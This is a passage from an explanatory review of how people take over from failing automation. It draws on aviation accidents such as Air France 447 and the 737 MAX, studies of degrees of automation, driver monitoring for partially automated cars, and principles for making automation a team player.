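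The warning then became misleading. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped at about the time the captain returned, although the aircraft was still stalled. The measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

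The BEA also found that the co-pilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude, so better design alone might not have saved them. Still, the case gives designers two things to check. A system that disengages should identify the failure that caused this, if it can, as well as list the functions it has lost. And an alarm that stops when the danger has passed should not also stop when the sensors can no longer measure the danger.

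### When automated systems interfere with each other

Mike Rayo and colleagues re-analyzed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to look for patterns of this kind in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025). Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, calls the method "automation centered process tracing". The analysts followed the automation through each event to see how a mismatch developed between the actual situation and what the people and machines were doing, and how it was resolved. This shows the part played by systems that were working as designed, which is easy to miss when looking for who made a mistake.

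Woods lists six findings with their sub-findings. The table rearranges them as things a designer can look for.

| What happens | What it does to the crew |
|---|---|
| Automation constrains, counteracts or overrules the crew | Their attempts to fix a worsening situation fail |
| One system obscures another's misbehaviour or wrong settings | They do not see the original fault |
| One system compensates for another's misbehaviour | They receive the aircraft in an unusual state that is harder to recover from |
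| A protective system misses a failure or gives a false alert | They diagnose the problem late or take the wrong action |
| A fault spreads between connected systems | Backups that looked independent can fail together |
| The configuration changes without a clear indication | They cannot tell who or what controls each function |
| Misbehaviour speeds up events or comes at a busy time | They have less time to diagnose it than they expected |

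In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, automation counteracted the crew. A function called MCAS moved the tail surface to push the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. On the first flight, the captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, but MCAS kept pushing it down again because the crew did not stop the function itself. A person has taken over only when the automation can no longer reverse their corrections, so designers should check how the person can stop it from acting at all.

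A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, killing nine people, shows how one system can compensate for another's fault. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was at ground level, so the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it would for touchdown. The autopilot, which used a different altimeter, continued the approach and kept raising the nose to stay on the path with too little thrust. The aircraft slowed until it was close to stalling, and by then it was too low for the crew to recover. The compensation was silent, as in the fuel leak, but here both the fault and the compensation came from automation. Testing the autopilot alone would not have revealed the problem, because it was holding the path as intended.

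Rayo's findings on configuration deal most directly with takeovers. The crew of a modern aircraft must manage which automated systems are on, in which mode and with what authority. To take over, they have to work out what each system is controlling, then change several settings while the situation develops. Difficulty with this can produce transfers of control that are "bumpy, large, and late". A *bumpy transfer* is a change of control that disturbs the system because it comes late, suddenly or to an unprepared person. Delay can make the disturbance worse, because the longer the crew spends sorting out the configuration, the further the aircraft may be from where it should be when they gain control.

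Woods gives no counts for any of the findings, so a designer can learn from them what has gone wrong but not how often. The study's title refers to automation both helping and hindering, but all six findings concern the hindrance. Woods has also long held a position in this debate, which is a reason to compare the findings with other researchers' work.

### Which failures crews handle well

In her 2025 MIT thesis, *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, Perez Gago examined final investigation reports published worldwide between 2000 and 2024 and judged whether crews had responded appropriately to aircraft system failures. A higher percentage of crews did so in newer generations of aircraft, which counts against any simple claim that more advanced aircraft leave pilots less able to cope.

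Crews responded better to hydraulic and electrical failures than crews in an earlier study covering 1990 to 2000. They still responded poorly when the instruments and navigation or the autoflight systems failed, and they also responded poorly to fuel problems. Messages from the crew alerting system, which tells pilots what has failed, were associated with better responses to hydraulic and electrical failures but made no substantial difference for the other three types of problem.

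Perez Gago argues that a hydraulic system is relatively simple, so a message and a diagram can show the crew what has failed, what it means and what will happen next. After an instrument failure, the crew has to work out which other systems are affected, because many of them use the same data. Some failures also gave only delayed or subtle signs. Air France 447 fits this description closely, since blocked speed probes led to the loss of the autopilot, the thrust control and the stall protection. Adding an alert for every component may therefore help crews a lot with simple failures but very little with failures that affect many systems.

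Her results are correlations, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in more than their alerts, perhaps including how airlines train the crews. Her percentages come from investigation reports, so they apply to failures serious enough to investigate.

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), made 29 findings and 18 recommendations. It followed up a 1996 FAA report that had found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. According to Claims Journal (2013), the working group was particularly concerned about failures for which there was no checklist, or for which the checklist did not completely apply. In those cases a crew has to understand the system well enough to improvise, as Bainbridge had warned thirty years earlier. *Automation Vulnerabilities* (Rosenkrans, 2014) adds that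 some pilots told the group they had struggled when a controller suddenly changed the route and they relied only on the automation to get back to the best path. This matches the pattern that Trippe and Mauro found in their reports. Woods and Sarter were both members of the working group, so its agreement with the cockpit studies is weaker evidence than it may seem.

### Software services

The same failures appear in the large computer systems behind online services, which use automation to spread traffic, install updates and restart failed components. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, reviewed incidents from the VOID, a collection she runs of more than 10,000 software incident reports. She searched for terms such as "load balancing" and "self-healing", which produced 459 reports, and kept 189 after reading and coding them. In 75% of these,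 people had to intervene to resolve the problem.

Nash coded whether automation in these incidents detected a problem, contributed to it, helped solve it or hindered the engineers trying to fix it. The last role resembles Rayo's finding that automation can counteract a crew.

On 20 October 2025, a breakdown in Amazon's cloud disabled many apparently unrelated services, and Woods treats the outage as a benchmark case of this kind of failure. Amazon used redundant automated processes to maintain the network address of a database service, which was supposed to make the service more reliable. By Amazon's own account, two of these processes got out of step and left the address record empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to correct it manually.

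The 75% figure shows that engineers regularly have to take over from automation in serious incidents, so a company that removes the people who know how to do this is taking a risk. It does not mean that automation needs human help three times out of four, because the VOID largely leaves out failures that automation fixed before customers noticed. If a program restarts a failed server within a second, for example, probably nobody writes a report.

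### What accident samples cannot show

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, point out that the aviation industry collects a great deal of data on rare failures and very little on what people do to make ordinary flights succeed. Some people argue for reducing the pilot's role because analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, but that figure leaves out every flight on which a pilot stopped a problem from becoming an accident. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning*, report that data from normal flights show pilots dealing with malfunctions regularly.

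It is hard to know whether something found in accidents helped to cause them without also knowing how often it occurs when nothing goes wrong. KUNC's *Air safety on autopilot problems spur investigation* (2011) covered early results from a study group advising an FAA committee, apparently the one that reported in 2013. Pilots had made manual flying errors in a majority of the accidents the group studied, but safety auditors had also recorded such errors on one in four normal flights. The errors may still be dangerous, since they were more common in the accidents, but most flights on which they occur end safely.

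Air France 447 is an even better example. In its investigation, the BEA studied thirteen other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had temporarily lost their speed readings in cruise. The evidence did not suggest that those crews had carried out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and four of the crews had not identified the problem as unreliable airspeed. Yet all of them kept control, and their altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents. These flights suggest that a crew could skip the procedure safely as long as nobody made a large and lasting change to the aircraft's pitch. Someone who had studied only the accident might instead conclude that the failure to diagnose the fault and follow the procedure doomed the aircraft.

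This is useful to designers because helping a startled person leave a stable system alone for a minute is easier than making sure they diagnose a rare sensor fault within seconds. Thirteen flights are a small sample, and the BEA could study only events that crews or airlines had recorded well enough. Researchers can partly make up for this by putting many crews through the same event in a simulator and observing both those who cope and those who do not. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) did this with unexpected events on simulated Boeing 747s and Airbus A330s, comparing the strategies of successful crews with those of crews who got into difficulty.

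## Deciding what to automate and keeping the person ready

Designers have to decide which functions to automate, and what the person will do in the meantime, before they design any warnings. That choice largely determines how much the person knows when the automation fails. The designers of the motorway car in the opening example have roughly four options.

| Option | What the driver does on the motorway | Main cost |
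|---|---|---|
| Automate less | Steers, while the car holds its speed and distance | The driver still tires and makes ordinary driving errors |
| Keep the person making high-level decisions | Chooses the speed, the lane and when to overtake, while the car carries this out | The driver gets less relief, and joint decisions can be slow |
| Let the person look away but monitor their readiness | Watches a film in the driver's seat | The car must cope alone until the driver is ready, and its sensors cannot tell whether the driver understands the traffic |
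| Remove the person as the safeguard | Sleeps, or stays at home | The car must reach a safe state after any failure, which adds equipment and restricts where it can drive |

Level 2 systems do not fit neatly into any of these rows, because the driver has to keep watching but has little to decide. They are probably cheaper to build than the last two options, because the driver handles everything the car cannot. But they rely on the kind of vigilance that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

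Endsley, whose concept of situation awareness came up earlier, advises designers to use autonomy only where necessary, so that people stay engaged, according to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016). The experiments behind this advice go back to the 1990s.

### Recovering after a failure

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The amount of control people kept ranged from making every decision themselves to leaving every decision to the program. Then the program failed, and they had to decide alone. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had gone from actively working on the problem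 to passively following what the program did.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes drift towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they got there. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the task required planning. Each division assigned monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and implementing it to the student, the computer or both. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the students had to take full manual control at three random moments, for one minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the students answered questions about the situation.

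Students dealt with the most boxes when they did all the planning and choosing and the computer only helped carry out their choices. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer came up with the options together, perhaps because this gave the students too much to do. So keeping people involved in decisions by offering them suggestions to consider may slow them down.

The best arrangement for normal operation was not the best for failures, which a designer who looked only at the normal results would have missed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which appears to cover the same experiment, reports that people recovered less well after a failure if the computer had been implementing the actions.

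### Eighteen experiments together

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined eighteen experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more of the work within a stage or reached a later one. A car that points out a slow lorry ahead automates the early stages, and one that decides to overtake has reached the third.

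The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. This correlation ranges from +1, if more automation always went with better performance, to −1, if it always went with worse performance.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
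|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help when it worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

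The results behind the average for failures vary widely. Five of the nine experiments found worse manual performance after higher degrees of automation, and the other four did not. The 1995 navigation experiment had one of the strongest negative correlations, at −0.84. The correlation in the experiment with the boxes was almost exactly zero, even though automating the implementation had harmed recovery. This is possible because the correlation measures only whether performance keeps getting worse as automation increases, and performance did not follow that pattern across the ten arrangements.

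The harm seemed much greater where automation had moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers suggested that people who still choose actions themselves stay aware enough to continue without the machine. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern.

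The advice is plausible, but the number behind it is weakly supported. Six experiments crossed the boundary, and judging by their individual results, only two measured manual performance after a failure. Both came from the Berlin group that two of the meta-analysis's four authors belonged to. Designers have good reason to be careful at the boundary, but other groups still need to test it.

### Do professionals show the same effect?

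Most participants in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Three of the eighteen studies used experts, and their results did not differ noticeably from the others, but three studies are too few to establish whether expertise makes a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using computerised procedures that were either manual or automated to one of three degrees. During the test, a valve failed to close. With more automation, the crews did not handle this significantly worse, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine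 systems".

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computerised procedures kept working, so the crews never had to recover from a failure of the automation.
- The measure of situation awareness covered whether operators knew which readings mattered, which is different from knowing what those readings currently were.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they were more out of the loop with more automation.
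- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains there came with losses elsewhere.

The first objection, that the crews did not have to take over the procedures, is the most serious. The automation was still helping them with the valve. Crews might well do better with more automation in that situation, which would be a good reason to keep fault-handling aids running when another part of the system fails. But we can learn little from this about a driver whose lane keeping system has just stopped steering.

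Still, the objections do not show that professionals are subject to the effect. Operators who feel out of the loop may perform well, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more broadly, as they did in an earlier exchange with Kaber, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks cannot predict how people will perform in a control room. They would rather study realistic work and derive design principles from it. Designers of a plant or a cockpit should probably treat the laboratory results as a reason to test recovery with their own operators, and not assume that the effect will be the same size.

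### Is partial automation the worst choice?

Norman later warned that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". He repeated the concern in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), written with Stephen Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and Edwin Hutchins. They drew on experience in aviation to argue that drivers would struggle both to stay attentive while a car did most of the driving and to step in at short notice.

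Norman's complaint about intermediate automation is compatible with the advantages that some experiments found in it, because the experiments used "intermediate" in a different sense. Norman objected to intermediate *intelligence*, meaning automation that can take control but cannot handle every abnormality. Endsley and her colleagues varied *control*, meaning how much of the work the person keeps. The autopilot in the 747 accident had complete control of the roll but limited ability to deal with a failed engine. A program that recommends routes may have far more information than its users and still leave every decision to them.

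In most of these experiments, the researchers chose when the automation failed, regardless of how capable it would have been in real use. The experiments therefore did not test whether a system that handles 99% of situations is more dangerous than one that handles 80%. They do suggest that people recover less well the more they have delegated. That would make the most automated system, not a moderately automated one, the hardest to take over from.

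Norman could still be right about overall danger, because the danger also depends on how often people have to take over. Suppose one car needs its driver to take over 100 times a year and the driver fails 1% of the time, which gives one failure a year. A better car needs the driver only 20 times a year, but the driver is now less attentive and fails 20% of the time, which gives four failures. An excellent car needs the driver once a year and the driver fails 50% of the time, which gives an average of half a failure. In this example, the middle car is the most dangerous, even though the driver is worst at taking over in the excellent car.

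With other numbers the middle car would be the safest, so a designer has to estimate both rates for the actual system. A company should also measure takeovers again each time it improves its automation, since the drivers may have become less attentive. If they can no longer take over reliably, the company can give them back part of the task or make the car able to stop safely without them. Either way, it gives up some of the convenience or low cost that made supervised automation attractive.

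### Giving the person something to do

One way to keep people involved is to leave them the final decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets for a pilot. In one condition, the pilot still decided when to release the weapon. In the fully automated condition, the computer decided that too. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they made the decision themselves. This supports giving people a decision that matters, although the experiment measured attention during normal operation and did not test recovery from a failure.

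Another way is *adaptive automation*, which changes the division of work according to the situation or the operator's state. For example, a system could hand back a task when the operator has little to do and take it over again when they are busy. In a review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that adaptive systems generally improved task performance and helped operators understand the automation. There was some evidence that operators also recognised failures and recovered from them better, but the research was limited. The systems worked better when they followed the same etiquette as human crew members. The drawback is that every change in the division of work is another mode change, which people can miss. A driver who doesn't notice that the car has handed back the steering is worse off than one who has been steering all along.

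People may also be better prepared if they choose when to take over. In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) put sixteen drivers in a simulator for twelve drives each. The car drove itself for about five minutes while the driver did a visual search task on a laptop. In some drives, a recorded voice then asked the driver to take over. In others, the driver had to start the takeover without a prompt after completing 280 searches. The takeovers had no time limit, and the car kept controlling its own speed. After each takeover, the driver had to change lanes, sometimes with another vehicle in the blind spot.

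Drivers who started the takeover themselves were more engaged in driving and paid more attention to the road. They took an average of 9.5 seconds between stopping the search task and requesting control, compared with 5 seconds when the voice called drivers back, and kept their hands on the wheel longer before making the request. They probably used some of this time to prepare. They also pushed harder against the steering assistance that stayed on after the takeover, so assistance that helps drivers who were called back may annoy those who chose to take over. The drivers had instructions about when to take over, so the study cannot show how drivers behave when they are bored or suddenly distrust the car.

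### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected manual control skills to fade in people who mostly monitor. In a study published in 2014, Casner and three colleagues tested this with sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots handled routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation switched off. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised these skills.

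The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the usual displays, they made more frequent and more serious errors in keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who more often thought about other things while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Testing sixteen pilots once cannot show how much skill they have lost, because nobody tested them before they began flying highly automated aircraft. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map display. But the results suggest that hand-flying an aircraft down to a runway in good weather, with every display working, leaves out the most fragile part of the skill. Practice should include working out where the aircraft is, what has failed and what to do next. Air France 447 shows that pilots also need to practise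 handling the aircraft in unfamiliar conditions, since its co-pilots had not trained to fly manually at high altitude.

Simulator time for regular practice is expensive, and practising on real flights means temporarily giving up the automation's precision with passengers on board. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to let crews fly manually when conditions are suitable, such as when the workload is low. Drivers get no such training, and even those who often drive manually almost never practise working out what motorway traffic is doing after looking away for ten minutes. A carmaker that relies on drivers to do this has to assume that a driver may never have tried it before the first real takeover.

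### Checking that the driver is ready

If the design depends on a driver who may lose attention, the car needs a way to monitor the driver. The simplest sensor measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. It can miss a relaxed hand that exerts no force, and a weight hung on the wheel can register as a hand. Touch sensors in the rim can detect a relaxed hand, but neither kind of sensor detects where the driver is looking.

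A camera facing the driver can estimate where the head and eyes point and whether the eyelids are closing. It can detect a driver reading a phone with one hand on the wheel, which a steering sensor cannot. Some sunglasses or a hand in front of the face can block its view. Even a perfect camera would measure only where the eyes point, so it would not detect that a driver staring at the road was thinking about work. This probably matters, since the pilots in Casner's study whose thoughts wandered more often tended to do worse at the thinking that manual flight requires.

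The car should check different things depending on whether the driver has to watch the road, as at level 2, or only has to be available, as at level 3. The lane keeping regulation treats a level 3 driver as available if the car has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head or body movement, or an input to the controls. This test rules out a driver who is asleep or has collapsed, but someone absorbed in a film can easily pass it, and it doesn't measure how long the driver will need to understand the traffic.

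When a level 2 driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder, usually a message followed by sounds or vibration. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published a study of fourteen people who each drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles (19,000 kilometres) with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the wheel. But a person can nudge a wheel without looking up, so a quick response is poor evidence that the driver has looked at the road.

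It is also uncertain how much attention drivers lose. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, did a meta-analysis because earlier studies had conflicting results. In some, drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation on, while in others they did not. Results also conflicted on whether it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload or about the same workload as manual driving. A carmaker therefore cannot assume that its drivers will behave like those in a published study, and needs to record where they look after weeks of use, when the novelty has worn off.

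False reminders also do harm, because a driver who gets a warning while holding the wheel and watching the road learns that it means "move the wheel", and may respond the same way when the warning is justified. A camera-based reminder that stops only when the driver looks at the road at least prompts a useful action. A camera is therefore the better choice for a level 2 car, preferably with a touch sensor in the wheel, since a driver with two or three seconds to avoid a stopped lorry needs both eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

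## Making coordination between person and machine explicit

Once designers have decided what to automate, they have to work out what the person and the machine need to communicate to each other. Two pilots settle most of this through training and habit, but a machine sends only the messages its designers thought of. Designers therefore have to specify rules that people mostly follow without noticing.

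Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, tried to state those rules in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), with co-authors including Feltovich and David Woods. They started from Herbert Clark's research on how much two people must coordinate just to talk, and extended it to relay races, driving in traffic and coaching school football teams.

Researchers call work *joint activity* if the participants intend to work together and each one's actions depend on the others'. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet. A driver who watches a film while the car steers is in a similar position, because for most of the journey neither has to adjust to the other. When the car reaches roadworks, the two have to coordinate within seconds.

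### The Basic Compact

People in a joint activity make a usually tacit agreement that Klein and colleagues call the *Basic Compact*. They agree to repair misunderstandings, to tell the others before they drop out, and to coordinate even if this means postponing some of their own goals. They also take on smaller duties, such as acknowledging signals and showing how they understood them.

The chapter's main example is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he wants to follow Alice. If she knows he is following, she will drive more slowly and avoid complicated shortcuts. But if a friend arranges the convoy for them, Bob cannot be sure Alice has agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and stop following her, and she may then circle back to look for him. Both behave sensibly, but the convoy fails because they never confirmed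 the arrangement with each other.

Someone who buys a car with automated lane keeping is in much the same position as Bob. They learn about the arrangement from a manual or a salesperson, and they may not find out what the car will do until they first take over.

For takeovers, the most important requirement is that the machine warn people before it stops doing its job. The 747's autopilot approached its limit gradually, so a different design could have warned the crew, but on Air France 447 the speed readings failed too suddenly for an earlier warning. Designers can require a warning wherever the machine can detect an approaching limit, but they need another safeguard for failures it cannot detect in advance.

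The duty also applies to the person. A driver who falls asleep stops participating without notice, which is one reason the lane keeping regulation requires checks that the driver is available.

### What partners need from each other

According to Klein and colleagues, people who coordinate well can predict what the others will do and how long it will take. They can also redirect one another, and they have enough *common ground*, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Common ground includes what everyone knew at the start, what has happened since, and what the situation is now. A driver who looks up from a film to take over the car may have only the knowledge they started with.

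People who share a lot of knowledge can bring each other up to date quickly. In one case, a senior anaesthetist left the operating room during a quiet phase. While he was away, the patient's heart rate fell, and his junior colleague treated it and paged him. By the time he came back, the treatment had made the heart beat too fast. He glanced at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat, and his colleague replied that it was better than a slow one. That reply corrected his understanding, and they could start looking for the cause of the original fall. Most drivers would learn much less from a dashboard message that short, because they don't have an expert's knowledge of the system to fill in the gaps.

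People who follow a shared routine can also learn from silence. If a colleague always reports a certain problem, their silence suggests there is no problem. This inference is reliable only if the colleague can detect the problem. A driver whose car has warned about missing lane markings fifty times may reasonably take its silence to mean that the markings are fine, even when the camera is following an old line that the road crew failed to remove.

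Designers also cannot assume that people have seen everything on a display. Klein, Woods and their colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared screen. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure. The same problem arises whenever an automated system shows a message and cannot detect a reply.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduced the requirements for automation to two. *Observability* means people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. *Directability* means they can easily redirect it when they recognise a need to step in. Christoffersen and Woods argued that many systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that give them too little information.

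Later authors treat *predictability*, the ability to foresee what a partner will do, as a separate requirement. This is useful for takeovers, because a person needs to know both what the automation is doing now and when it will reach its limit.

Klein, Woods and three colleagues also listed ten challenges for designers who want automation to be a "team player". Some concern what the person has to know before taking over. The automation has to behave predictably, make its status and intentions obvious, and direct attention to what matters without burying it in trivial messages. Other challenges concern what the machine has to detect about the person. It needs some model of what the person is doing, and it has to interpret signals such as a pause. A car that cannot do this will treat a driver who is checking the mirrors the same as one who is ignoring its request to take over.

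The person also needs some influence over what happens next, so the list includes automation that people can redirect, goals they can negotiate, and plans that both sides treat as provisional. For example, a driver might prefer to leave the motorway before the roadworks, but can't arrange this if the car can only call for an immediate takeover. The last two challenges apply throughout. The automation has to keep to the Basic Compact, which includes signalling that it is about to fail, and everyone has to keep the effort of coordination low.

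### Turning principles into requirements

To build "observability", an engineer must know who needs to see what. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed *interdependence analysis* to work this out. Two of them, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, had worked with Klein on joint activity.

Johnson and colleagues' method covers both essential help and help that is merely useful. In their experience, the optional help often separates great teams from good ones. Norman's imagined first officer gives this kind of help when he remarks on his growing corrections.

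Designers first break the job into small steps and list what each step requires, such as sensing something, making a decision or moving an object. Next they list the possible ways of sharing the work. A robot might perform a step with a person's support, or the other way round. For each step and arrangement, they give one colour to the party performing the step and another to the party supporting it.

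| Colour | Party performing the step | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability needed, but not enough | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A step with a yellow performer and a red supporter needs particular care, because the performer will sometimes fail and the supporter can't help. Emergency braking for a stopped lorry is such a step if the driver has been reading.

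The designers then choose which arrangements to support. For each one, they ask who has to observe what, who has to predict what, and how each party can direct the other. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot built by Terrence Fong. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it was able to drive through one. A person could often judge this from a picture, which led to three requirements:

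- The person has to be able to see the obstacle.
- The robot has to request help every time it is unsure, before it moves on.
- The answer has to change what the robot does.

Fong used a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question, so the person took over a single decision. If the person did not answer in time, the robot made the decision itself.

Several interfaces could meet the same requirements, so designers must use judgement to choose one. They also have to check how each addition affects the rest of the system. A guide dog makes up for its owner's blindness, but the owner then needs a way to direct the dog. Similarly, a camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road works only if the driver's face stays in view, so the car also needs a way to report that the camera is blocked.

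Johnson and colleagues say little about how to find out what operators need. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) recommends interviewing people who do the job. The guide, written mainly at the US research organisation MITRE, suggests 90-minute interviews with at least three to five experts in each role. Designers then use the answers to adapt a set of general requirements on observability, predictability, directability and seven related themes. McDermott and colleagues wrote the guide because they observed that developers rarely use the published advice on human-machine teams when building operational systems.

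### A test in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the challenge to encourage the development of robots that could help after disasters. In the virtual round in 2013, each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose and turn on a valve. Signals took at least half a second to arrive. Johnson and Bradshaw's institute, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), entered a team that designed its system with interdependence analysis. The team won with 52 points out of 60, and the runner-up scored 39.

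The analysis helped the team decide where to spend its nine months of preparation. The operator could recognise the hose easily and the robot could not, so the team had the operator mark the hose's position by dragging a virtual hose onto the picture, rather than writing software to recognise it. Because of the half-second delay, the operator could do almost nothing to help the robot balance, so the team worked hard on making the robot walk reliably by itself. The operator and the robot could each position the robot's hand, but neither could do it reliably, so the team supported both options.

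The most useful lesson for takeovers is that operators need to be able to adjust a script while it runs. The team recorded a successful attempt at grasping and lifting the hose, then had the robot play the whole sequence back automatically. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then made the script run one step at a time and display each action beforehand. The operator could now see an error coming but could only abort the script and make a new one. The script became useful when the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

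In the competition, the team ran about ten scripts in each of its five attempts at the hose task. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. The operator made an average of seven corrections per attempt, and 8 of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered every time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling individual joints. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five attempts. A designer who looked only at how often each control was used might have removed it.

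The result shows that a team can use the method under pressure and build something that works very well, but it doesn't show that the method caused the win, because no second IHMC team prepared without it. The team may have won because it had better engineers or better walking software. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method.

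Later rounds do not settle the question. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that IHMC came first or second in all three phases of the challenge. According to The Robot Report, IHMC's operator at the finals could take control when the robot seemed stuck, and the third-placed team used a similar method. But TRACLabs, whose team also kept the operator as involved as possible, came fourth in the virtual round and ninth in the finals. Ordinary engineering mattered too: ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes a team that never fell but failed at the cutting task twice, because of a program design error and a broken arm.

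The operators were also in a much easier position than a driver, because they watched the robot throughout and a robot standing in front of a hose can usually wait while someone thinks. The competition is therefore better evidence for operating robots remotely than for regaining the attention of a driver who is watching a film.

### The roadworks, step by step

Suppose the car in the opening example also has a map, which may show the roadworks in advance but could be out of date. The driver cannot help to spot them while watching the film. Only the driver can steer through the cones, but the car has to stay in its lane until the driver is ready. Each therefore depends completely on the other at a different moment, and they have to coordinate when the driver takes over.

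The table works through one possible design.

| Step | Actor | Information needed | Signal | Acknowledgement | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the roadworks | Car | Where they begin and whether the car can handle them | A message that the driver will soon need to drive | Driver taps the message | The map is out of date, so the car detects only the first cones |
| Request the takeover | Car | Whether the driver is in the seat and awake | The film stops, a light comes on and a tone sounds | Driver looks up and holds the wheel | Driver holds the wheel but looks at a phone |
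| Understand the situation | Driver | Nearby vehicles, the temporary lanes and the speed limit | A display of the roadworks and the vehicles that the car has detected | Driver looks at the road and mirrors, which a camera can partly confirm | Driver looks but misses a motorcycle |
| Transfer control | Driver | Which functions the driver is about to receive | Driver presses a button on the wheel | Car releases the steering and speed together and displays "You are driving" | Driver thinks the car still controls the speed |
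| Settle into the temporary lane | Driver | Whether any steering assistance is still on | Driver steers steadily between the cones | Car removes the takeover message | Steering assistance follows the old lane markings |
| Stop if the driver does not respond | Car | Whether the driver has taken control | A message that the car is stopping, with hazard lights for other traffic | Driver takes over late, or other drivers make room | Driver grabs the wheel while the car is braking, and it is unclear who is steering |

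The last column is probably the most useful, because each failure needs a different remedy. A clearer message might help a driver who thinks the car still controls the speed, but no message will help with an out-of-date map, so the car has to be able to slow down or stop without the driver. Some of the acknowledgements, especially a hand on the wheel, are also weak evidence that the driver is ready.

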